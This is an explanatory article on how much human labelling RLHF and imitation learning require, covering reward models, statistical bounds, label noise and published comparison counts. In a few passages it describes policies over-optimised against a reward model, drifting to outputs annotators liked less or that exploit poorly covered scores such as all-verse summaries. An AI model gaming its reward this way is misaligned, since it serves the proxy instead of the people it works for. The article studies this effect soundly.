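# How much human labelling it takes to train AI from feedback and demonstrations, and what makes it costly

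## How a machine learns from human judgements and examples

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training an AI system on a task whose goal nobody can write down in code. In imitation learning, people carry out the task and the system learns to reproduce what they did. In RLHF, the system makes attempts, people judge them, and training shifts the system towards the kind people preferred. Developers use both methods on chatbots, and researchers have used both on robots. Both methods depend on paid workers who read, watch, write or steer, one item at a time.

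The amount of human labelling required varies widely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do backflips with less than an hour of human judgements. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, needed thousands of hours of paid labelling to train a model that writes summaries of a sentence or two.

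Summarising illustrates how the two methods work. Suppose a local newspaper reports that the town council will close the Mill Bridge for eight months from March, that a free ferry will run in the meantime, and that shopkeepers fear for their trade. A developer wants a language model to summarise the article in one sentence. A language model is a network trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Without further training, it may continue the article instead of summarising it. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, a rule that maps a situation (here the article) to an action (here the summary), and the developer's job is to change that policy.

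### Training on a written answer

The direct way is to show the model what a summary looks like. The developer sends the article to an annotator, who writes one demonstration: "Council to close Mill Bridge for eight months from March; free ferry planned, shops worried." The prompt is the article followed by a cue such as "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), which Stiennon and colleagues used to mark where the summary should begin.

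Training then goes through the annotator's sentence token by token. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss, the number that training tries to make small, depends on the probability it gave to the token the annotator actually wrote:

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the annotator's t-th token, π is the policy, and the sum runs over the whole answer. If the model gave "ferry" a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss; at 0.9 it would add only 0.11. In supervised fine-tuning, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over many articles. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 this way on sets of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 human-written summaries. In the robotic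 counterpart, behaviour cloning, the model learns to predict the demonstrator's next movement from the robot's sensor readings, rather than the next token from the text so far. Its small errors can build up over a long task.

The loss measures how closely the model matches the annotator's wording, which is not quite what the developer cares about. It penalises a model for leaning towards "boat" where the annotator wrote "ferry", and for leaning towards "weeks" where the annotator wrote "months", though only the second would mislead a reader. Stiennon and colleagues gave this as a reason for looking beyond demonstrations. They added that the loss also rewards a model for putting probability on every demonstration in the set, including careless ones.

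### Training on a choice between two answers

In the second method, the annotator judges text that the model writes. Suppose the model produces two summaries of the bridge article. Summary A reads "The council will shut the Mill Bridge for eight months and run a ferry." Summary B reads "The council has shut the Mill Bridge after complaints from shopkeepers." The annotator reads the article, sees that B gets both the timing and the shopkeepers wrong, and picks A. This choice is one comparison, also called a preference label.

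A choice between two sentences cannot directly serve as a training signal for the thousands of other sentences the model might write, so the usual procedure inserts a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, r. To connect these numbers to human choices, researchers assume a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

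P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo scale in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates how often one beats the other. Predictions depend only on the gap between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes none of them. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data had an average reward of zero.

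The reward model's loss follows from the formula. For each comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the annotator preferred A and the reward model scores A two points above B, the loss is 0.13. If the model instead scores B two points above A, the loss is 2.13 and the correction to the weights is larger. Annotators make mistakes even on easy pairs, but the plain formula assigns almost no probability to a mistake when the gap in scores is wide. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random.

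The last step trains the policy. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. This loop saves human labelling because no person takes part in it. Stiennon and colleagues ran it for a million summaries, using a reward model trained on about 65,000 human comparisons.

The danger is that the policy drifts towards text unlike anything the annotators saw, where the reward model's scores mean little. The standard protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting point, usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

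R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

The logarithm, averaged over the new policy's own outputs, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the old one. The coefficient β sets how much each unit of divergence is penalised, so the developer's choice of β in effect limits how far training moves the policy. With one of their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues ended at a divergence of 3.8 when β was 0.10 and 19.0 when it was 0.05. Their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a divergence of 14. This makes a typical summary about a million times likelier under the new policy than under the old, but over some forty tokens that is a factor of only about 1.4 per token.

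Optimizing a policy further against a reward model does not always improve its output. As policies were optimized more and more against an early reward model, annotators at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had reported a milder trade-off, in which letting the policy diverge further from the original model gave higher reward but less natural text.

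The method worked well within a sensible budget. When a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on comparisons, annotators preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure for a supervised model ten times its size was 43%. All the comparisons concerned Reddit posts, but the larger feedback-trained model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries.

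Developers today generally use both methods, demonstrations first and then comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists a newer third stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. This stage doesn't need a person to judge each output. Developers still use preference training for qualities such as tone and helpfulness, for which no such program exists.

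### Labels that do not add up

Demonstrations and comparisons give a model different kinds of information, so 1,000 of each don't add up to 2,000 equivalent labels. The demonstration of the bridge summary gives the model a target at each of its twenty or so tokens. The comparison records only which of two whole sentences the annotator preferred, and both might be poor. A rating, such as 5 out of 7, scores a single output, but each annotator has to decide privately what a 5 means. Robotics groups often count hours of recording instead. At ten readings a second, an hour contains 36,000 pairs of situation and action, but neighbouring pairs are nearly identical, and if each attempt takes a minute, the hour contains only sixty attempts.

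One comparison may teach a reward model more than another. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons of longer video clips taught the model more per clip but less per frame. The value of a comparison relative to a rating also varies. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) measured how quickly ranking and rating each produced stable scores for competing summarising systems. Ranking gave more reliability per minute of annotator time for coherence. For repetition, rating on a scale did better at first, and ranking caught up only with more annotation.

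Time is the one measure that all these labels share, and judging an output usually takes less time than producing one. Scheurer and colleagues had the same annotators do several jobs on the same Reddit posts. Comparing two summaries took 61.5 seconds on average, while writing one took 195.5 seconds, a little over three times as long. This ratio is rough, because whichever job came first probably included the time spent reading the post. The gap is not larger because a judge still has to read the source and both summaries, and avoids only the writing.

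When the candidate answers are long, reading them takes most of the time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query, twice as long as Scheurer's annotators took to write a short summary from scratch.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They drew support from computer science, where a route that visits every point of a network exactly once can be very hard to find but is easy to check. They noted that this advantage disappears when the output is a bare yes or no, because judging it takes as much work as answering the question, unless the system also has to explain its answer. Some other outputs are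 slow to judge, such as a novel, which somebody has to read to the end.

None of this proves that an hour of comparisons teaches a model more than an hour of demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that a fair test would have required as many hours of careful summary writing as they had spent on comparisons, and they did not run it because of the expense. For some tasks, though, the two methods can't be compared, because people can recognise success but can't demonstrate it. For example, few people could control the joints of a non-humanoid robot well enough to make it do a somersault.

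### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues showed annotators pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. Annotators could also call a tie or decline to compare. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. The policy and the reward model were trained while these comparisons were being collected, so annotators kept seeing new attempts by the policy.

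To check the method against a known standard, the team used tasks that already had a score and hid the score from the system. As controls, they also ran ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score, and a version in which a program answered the comparison questions by looking up the score.

| Task | Human comparisons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Close to training on the true score |
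| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most, mixed against training on the true score |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

Each run on the benchmark tasks took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. On the robotics tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's perfect labels. They were better on one task, because the annotators had been told to favour a robot that stood upright, which gave the system useful guidance. In most of the Atari games, human labels did as well as the same number of the program's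 labels or slightly worse, and the program could often get the same results with 40% fewer labels. In Qbert, the system never passed the first level with human feedback, possibly because the game's short clips were confusing to watch.

These well-known results rest on limited evidence. Each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, and the researchers did the labelling themselves for two of the robotics tasks and all three novel behaviours in the table. The evidence for collecting comparisons rather than scores is mixed. People were more consistent when giving comparisons than scores, and comparisons trained the reward model much better on the robotics tasks, but neither format was consistently better in the Atari games.

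Christiano and colleagues argued that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. Five thousand labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computer time for an Atari run cost about $25. Their conclusion holds when untrained people judge clips of a second or two, but not when one judgement takes seven minutes or requires a specialist.

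### The amount of feedback as a research problem

A year later, Leike and colleagues listed "amount of feedback" first among five obstacles to using reward models on harder tasks. They observed that a large enough model with unlimited data of the right kind could learn the correct reward function, if necessary by storing every case in a table. The open question was whether a reward model could become accurate enough on the labels that people can produce "within a realistic budget". They thought this depended on how well the model generalises, because a model that can extend each label to more cases nobody has judged needs fewer labels.

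They hoped that a system that had already learned concepts such as fairness or cooperation from other training might need only a few labels to tie them to the task. They also worried that a system that generalises differently from a person might fit every label and still behave strangely in situations the labels don't cover, and that more labels alone might not fix this.

A budget has more terms in it than the number of labels. The human part of the bill is

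total cost = number of labels × time per label × hourly price × overhead

Overhead is a multiplier that covers everything paid for beyond the labels used to train the model. Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators to take a training course, and drew 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool to check how well annotators agreed with one another. In *Preference Data*, Lambert adds the early batches from a new supplier, since buyers can expect to throw away much of that data for poor quality.

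In the Atari example, the four terms are 5,000 labels, 3.6 seconds per label, $7.25 an hour and an overhead factor of one, because the estimate leaves overhead out. Those labels take five hours of work. Collecting 5,000 labels for the long answers, at 419 seconds per comparison, would take 582 hours.

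## What one comparison tells a learner

Whether 5,000 labels are plenty or far too few depends on how much a learner can get out of each one. Take the two summaries of the bridge article again, and suppose that annotators from some large group prefer A to B with probability p. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, p fixes the gap between the two rewards:

Δ = r(A) − r(B) = log [p / (1 − p)]

The learner receives only individual choices, not p itself. Each choice is A with probability p, and the learner must infer Δ from these choices.

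### Measuring the size of a gap

Let y be 1 if the annotator picks A and 0 if the annotator picks B. The log-likelihood of the choice is

log L(Δ) = y log σ(Δ) + (1 − y) log [1 − σ(Δ)]

and its derivative with respect to Δ works out at y − p. The variance of this derivative is the Fisher information, the standard statistical measure of how sharply an observation separates one value of a quantity from nearby values. Since y equals 1 with probability p, the variance is

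I = p(1 − p)

Information from independent choices adds up, so after n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that an annotator prefers A. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100/[p(1 − p)] comparisons, which is 400 if annotators split evenly and about 1,100 if nine in ten prefer A.

This is because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle. If two summaries are equally good, raising the reward of one by 0.1 raises its win rate by 2.5 percentage points. If its win rate is already p = 0.9, the same increase adds only 0.9 of a point. Vote counts also vary less at p = 0.9, but not by enough to make up for the smaller change in win rate.

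Careless answers increase the number of comparisons needed, especially for lopsided pairs. With the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues allowed for, the number rises from 400 to about 490 at p = 0.5, and from about 10,000 to about 70,000 at p = 0.99. The increase is much larger at p = 0.99 because random votes for the worse output far outnumber genuine ones.

### Settling which output is better

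A developer who only wants to know which summary is better can take a majority vote. The normal approximation puts the number of votes needed for 95% confidence at

n ≈ 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in one tail. This gives about 270 votes at p = 0.55 and about 8 at p = 0.75. The approximation is poor for very small numbers, so the last two vote counts in the table are exact.

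| Chance that the better output wins | Reward gap | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 | Votes for 95% confidence in the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 400 | No winner to find |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.248 | 404 | 270 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.188 | 533 | 8 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 1,111 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 10,101 | 1 |

Near-ties are therefore the best pairs for measuring the size of a gap, but the worst for finding a winner. Each vote on a near-tie reduces the uncertainty about the gap as much as a vote can, but finding a winner means reducing it until the range of plausible gaps excludes zero, which takes many votes when the gap is tiny. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of votes needed.

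Forty votes on an evenly matched pair give a standard error of about 0.3, which is enough to show that neither summary is far ahead. Collecting 270 votes would take 4.6 hours at the 61.5 seconds per comparison that Scheurer and colleagues measured, or 31 hours for long answers at 419 seconds each. The developer would gain little from the extra votes, because picking the wrong summary at p = 0.55 lowers the reward by only 0.2 points. Which pairs are worth sending to annotators therefore depends on what the developer wants to learn, and methods for choosing queries have to account for this.

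### From agreement to information

In practice developers rarely know p, but they often know how frequently two annotators agree. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, quote a figure of 73% for the comparisons behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that both annotators find it with the same probability q on every pair, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

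q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

The solution above one half is q = 0.84, so annotators who disagree on more than a quarter of the pairs would each be wrong on about a sixth of them.

A label that was always right would carry one bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A label that is right with probability q carries at most

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits, which comes to 0.36 at q = 0.84. It carries less if the learner could already have guessed the answer. Buying three labels per pair and taking the majority raises the accuracy to 93%, and five labels raise it to 97%, at three and five times the price.

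All three assumptions can fail. There may be no right answer when annotators choose between a plain summary and a lively one, and the calculation then counts real differences between people as mistakes. If two annotators believe the same fluent but false statement, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are.

Accuracy is also unlikely to be the same on every pair. Suppose that everyone correctly labels the 46% of pairs that are clear and guesses at random on the other 54%. Agreement is again 73%, but each annotator is now right only 73% of the time. A label carries 0.46 bits on average if the learner can tell which pairs are clear, and 0.16 if it can't. An agreement rate alone does not distinguish these cases.

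Bits here measure how much a vote reveals about which output is better, while Fisher information measures how much it helps estimate the gap between them. At p = 0.5, a vote carries no bits but the most Fisher information. Votes on two equal outputs can't identify a better one, but they are very good evidence that the gap is close to zero.

### Pooling comparisons across pairs

Nobody buys 270 votes on every pair. A reward model can manage with one or two because votes on one pair also change its scores for others. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe the fitting of a simple reward model as logistic regression. A language model turns each prompt and output into a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

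r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Each comparison then provides evidence about the weights θ through the difference between the two feature vectors. If a feature detects wrong dates, a vote against the bridge summary with the wrong timing lowers the score of every summary with the same fault.

How many comparisons does such a model need? Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, answered this on the assumption that the true reward has this linear form, that the features are fixed and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They studied the maximum-likelihood weights, which are the ones that minimise the reward model's loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a small correction term, these satisfy

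error ≤ C √( [d + log(1/δ)] / (γ² n) )

Here C is a constant and γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a gap equal to the largest reward the model allows. The bound therefore uses roughly the lowest value for the information in one comparison. Apart from the constants, the error is proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons, and a model with twice as many features needs twice as many for the same error.

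The n in this formula counts only human labels, not the far more numerous attempts that the reward model scores during policy training. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) analysed linear rewards and simple two-layer networks in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, and gave this difference as the reason a small amount of human feedback can be enough to train a policy well.

### Outputs that annotators rarely compared

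Zhu and colleagues measured the error on the kinds of differences between outputs that appear in the data. This error can be small even when the reward model is badly wrong about outputs that annotators rarely saw, and policy training can drift towards those outputs.

Suppose annotators have compared thousands of plain summaries with detailed ones, but have seen only one summary in verse, which won its comparison. The loss for that comparison is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the verse summary's score minus the other summary's score. This loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so maximum likelihood raises the score for verse as high as the model allows. Because of that one comparison, a policy trained on these scores would write only verse.

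Zhu and colleagues analysed a pessimistic alternative. It collects all the reward functions that remain plausible given the data, scores each policy by the least favourable one, and picks the policy with the highest score. Plausible scores for verse range from very high to very low, so the method no longer favours verse. For a toy problem with four possible outputs, they proved that a policy following the maximum-likelihood scores falls short of the best reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it is trained on. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

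The guarantee depends on the comparisons covering the features of the outputs that the best policy would produce, though not those of every possible output. If the best summaries are of a kind that no annotator has compared, the guarantee is worthless. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, where coverage is good, no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor.

Developers can't run the pessimistic procedure directly on a large neural network, because they have no practical way to list the plausible reward functions. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a substitute, since it keeps the policy near outputs that the data cover. Their result gives a statistical reason for the decline that Stiennon and colleagues observed when they optimised too hard against an early reward model.

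### Faster learning near the starting policy

The KL penalty also changes how quickly extra labels improve the policy. Without it, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring output, and a small error in the scores can switch it to a different output. The loss is then proportional to the error in the rewards, and getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons.

With the penalty, the best policy is a smooth reweighting of the starting one:

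π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

A small error in r now shifts the probabilities only slightly. Because the objective is flat at its maximum, a slight shift lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the shift. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that this loss is at most 1/β times the average squared error in the reward. The squared error falls as 1/n, so the number of comparisons needed grows only as 1/ε. Making ε ten times smaller takes ten times as many comparisons rather than a hundred. The paper also proves that no method can beat this rate.

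Their method needs only two rounds of data collection. Annotators first compare outputs from the starting policy, the developer trains an intermediate policy on those comparisons, and annotators then compare outputs from the intermediate policy. If the starting policy's outputs cover the features well enough, the size of the first batch hardly depends on ε.

The faster rate applies only when the target error ε is smaller than the penalty strength β, so a weaker penalty means the faster rate begins at a smaller error. Zhao and colleagues also set an easier goal, which is to get close to the best policy under the penalty, so their result doesn't guarantee the faster rate to a developer who wants a policy far from the starting point. The number of comparisons required still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

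### Large gaps and weak opponents

The exponential factor comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. An error in the estimated win probability turns into an error in the reward according to

reward error ≈ win-probability error / [p(1 − p)]

and for large gaps p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as e^(−Δ).

If an old summary has a reward of 0 and two new ones have rewards of 5 and 7, the new summaries beat the old one 99.3% and 99.9% of the time. Comparing each new summary only with the old one, it would take roughly 1,200 comparisons to tell with 95% confidence which new one is better. When the two new summaries are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, so three comparisons are enough for the same confidence.

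Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, built an algorithm on this observation. It compares outputs of the current policy with those of an opponent policy, and regularly replaces the opponent with the latest trained policy. Each replacement raises the opponent's reward by at least a fixed amount, so after about R rounds, where R is the size of the reward range, the two policies are close enough for comparisons to be informative. Chen and colleagues proved that, under a linear model of preferences, the number of comparisons their method needs grows as the seventh power of R, whereas earlier researchers had suspected that exponential growth was unavoidable. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also avoids exponential growth, by measuring progress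 in win probabilities instead of rewards.

R⁷ still grows quickly. At R = 5, where the best output beats the worst 99.3% of the time, R⁷ is about 78,000, while the exponential factor is about 22,000 if we take it to be e^(2R), the square of the error factor above. As R increases from 5, R⁷ becomes the smaller factor only once R exceeds about 6.6 points. This comparison ignores the constants.

The measured gains are modest. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model in place of annotators. Their method reached a win rate of 73.3% on unseen prompts, compared with 73.0% for an earlier exploration method and 72.4% for repeated rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a separate test, they changed only the source of the second answer in each pair. After three rounds, the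 policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both answers came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model.

### Why the bounds do not give a budget

A developer can't use these theorems to work out how many labels to buy, mainly because the answer depends on d, and the effective dimension of a language model's reward is unknown. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, the feature vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. Bringing √(d/n) down to 0.1 takes 100 comparisons per feature, or about 410,000 for LLaMA 7B. If annotators' preferences depend on only ten combinations of those features, such as accuracy, length and tone, 1,000 comparisons would be enough, about 400 times fewer. Developers also usually train the whole network rather than only the final weights, so the features change as the labels come in.

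The constants in the bounds are no more helpful. If the largest allowed reward is 5, the factor 1/γ² in Zhu's bound is about 22,600, because the bound has to hold for the least informative comparisons. Real data contain many closer pairs, which are more informative. Even for reinforcement learning in general, sharp and complete results exist only in relatively basic settings, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026). The theory is more useful as qualitative guidance: labels have diminishing returns, comparisons must cover the outputs that training will favour, and comparing against a weak opponent wastes annotators' time.

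### Random errors and the trained policy

The theorems assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran a controlled experiment to test how wrong labels affect the final policy. They cite error rates of 19 to 37% for crowd workers' preferences, measured against expert judgements.

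The researchers needed known right answers to control the labelling errors, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote eight outputs for each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs using the reward model's scores, corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the language model on the pairs with DPO. They then measured the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's output above the starting version's. They repeated each run five to ten times, on Reddit summaries and on dialogues with an assistant.

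When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. At error rates above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at an error rate of 45%, with win rates above 50%, and did harm only when the labels were random.

The number of votes needed to settle a pair suggests why the curve bends. When labels are wrong 20% of the time, about five votes are enough. At 30% it takes about 14, at 40% about 65, and at 45% about 270. The summarisation data contain 93,000 training prompts, or some 370,000 pairs at four per prompt. A dataset that large can average out a lot of error, but a developer with only a few thousand labels should not count on the same tolerance. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models, whose accuracy held up fairly well until 30 to 40% of labels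 were flipped.

Gao and colleagues compared three sources of labelling error: labels flipped at random, Bradley-Terry choices that are most error-prone on close pairs, and a judge whose scores contain random mistakes. At equal error rates, the three did similar harm. Discarding pairs with close scores improved the policy when errors came from close calls or an inaccurate judge, even though the best-performing setting removed more than half the data. It did not help with random flips, which affect clear pairs as often as close ones. Stronger KL penalties generally did not help and sometimes made results worse.

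The filter worked partly because Gao and colleagues used the true scores to decide which pairs were close. A real developer would have only estimated scores from a reward model fitted to the same noisy labels. Gao and colleagues also tested only one training method on one small family of models, with one kind of error at a time, and none of the errors was a bias shared by all annotators. If every annotator favours the longer summary, collecting more votes reinforces that bias instead of correcting it.

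## How many comparisons language models have used, and what more of them adds

Developers' comparison datasets for language models range from the low tens of thousands of comparisons to more than a million.

### Counts that developers have published

The table below begins with the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. A year later, in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found, using comparisons between pairs of paragraph-length answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected preferences from people holding open-ended conversations with a chatbot. Meta collected by far the largest of these comparison sets for Llama 2, its 2023 chat model.

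| Year | System | Comparisons | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Reddit summariser | 64,832 | Pairs of short summaries |
| 2021 | WebGPT | About 21,500 | About 16,000 for training, 5,500 for evaluation |
| 2022 | Anthropic's assistant | About 162,000 | 118,000 on helpfulness, 44,000 on harmfulness |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 1,418,091 | Helpfulness and safety, in weekly batches |

The rows of the table count slightly different things. Nakano's team bought many of the WebGPT comparisons to evaluate models and tune settings, then reused them for training. In Bai's data, a conversation typically yielded about four comparisons, so the 162,000 comparisons came from roughly 40,000 conversations. That count leaves out every pair on which the annotator expressed only the weakest preference, so Anthropic paid for more judgements than the table shows. Bai and colleagues had also trained their reward models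 on comparisons built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using any of these labels. A team that skipped that earlier training might need more labels to reach the same accuracy.

Annotators also had more to read for each comparison. An average example in the Llama 2 data, including the preceding conversation, was about 800 tokens long, more than twice the length of a Reddit post and its summary. The total amount annotators read therefore probably grew by more than the number of comparisons, which rose 22-fold between 2020 and 2023.

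These older figures are a poor guide to what leading developers use today. Lambert describes the collection of preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released fully open human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. For the newest models, outsiders don't know how many labels came from people and how many from other AI systems.

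### Accuracy gained per doubling

Researchers usually measure what extra comparisons add by holding some back as a test. A reward model's accuracy is the share of these test comparisons in which it scores the annotator's chosen output higher, and random guessing would get 50%.

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. In Nakano and colleagues' experiments, doubling the comparisons had the larger effect, raising accuracy by about 1.8 points, compared with 0.4 for doubling the model's size, though the trend with model size was noisy.

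Bai's team fitted a formula to their helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of comparisons. Doubling D adds 0.015 × log 2 to accuracy, whatever the starting point. The formula doesn't specify the base of the logarithm. A doubling adds 1.04 percentage points with natural logarithms, but only 0.45 with base 10. Natural logarithms seem likelier, since they are the usual convention in machine learning and bring the result close to Stiennon's. With them, a reward model with 100 billion parameters would reach about 71% accuracy with 40,000 comparisons, 72% with 80,000 and 73% with 160,000.

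| Data | Points per doubling of comparisons | Points per doubling of reward model size |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| WebGPT answers | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Helpful dialogue, natural logarithms | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The differences matter to a developer deciding whether to pay for labels or computing. On the Reddit summaries, making the reward model about one and a half times larger would have helped as much as doubling the labels. On the WebGPT answers, the model would have had to be about 23 times larger. These slopes do not hold in general. When Bai's team trained their own reward models on Stiennon's summaries, the curves changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted them.

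Because each doubling of the comparisons adds the same gain, the number of labels needed for each further point rises rapidly. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons takes three doublings, which add about 3.3 points on Stiennon's trend. At the 61.5 seconds per comparison that Scheurer and colleagues measured, the extra 56,000 labels would take about 960 hours. The next 3.3 points would need another 448,000 labels, or about 7,650 hours, if the trend held that far.

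More comparisons can't keep raising a reward model's agreement with annotators forever, because annotators disagree with one another. On news summaries, Stiennon's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model matched the annotators' choices 66.5% of the time, while two annotators matched each other 66.9% of the time. Such a model can still improve, even past the rate at which annotators agree with one another. If annotators are each independently right on 84% of pairs, two of them agree on only 73%, but a reward model that was always right would agree with each of them on 84%.

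Errors in the test labels also make the improvement look smaller than it is. If a reward model is right with probability a and annotators with probability q, and their errors are independent, the measured accuracy is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With q = 0.84, each point of true accuracy raises measured accuracy by only 0.68 of a point, so a measured gain of 1.1 points would correspond to a true gain of about 1.6.

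### From a better reward model to a better policy

Developers buy comparisons to get a better policy, so one more point of reward model accuracy matters only as far as it improves the policy. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling (also called rejection sampling), in which the policy generates N answers and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one.

Suppose that, among the possible answers to a prompt, true quality and the reward model's score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Standard results then give

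accuracy = ½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

gain from best-of-N = ρ × e(N)

where the gain is in standard deviations of true quality and e(N) is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For N = 64, e(N) is about 2.34. Raising true accuracy from 72% to 73% raises ρ from 0.637 to 0.661, and the gain from 1.49 to 1.55 standard deviations. One point of accuracy thus makes the improvement about 4% larger. That is worth having if the model will answer millions of questions, but a developer could easily fail to detect it in a test with a few hundred human judgements.

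The calculation assumes that the reward model's errors are spread evenly, but in practice they are more common on pairs of answers close in quality, where they matter less. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 was correct on 63% of pairs overall, but on 81% of those in which annotators thought one answer significantly better and only 55% of those they could barely separate. If extra labels improve accuracy only on the close pairs, overall accuracy rises but the policy barely changes, because either answer would have been acceptable.

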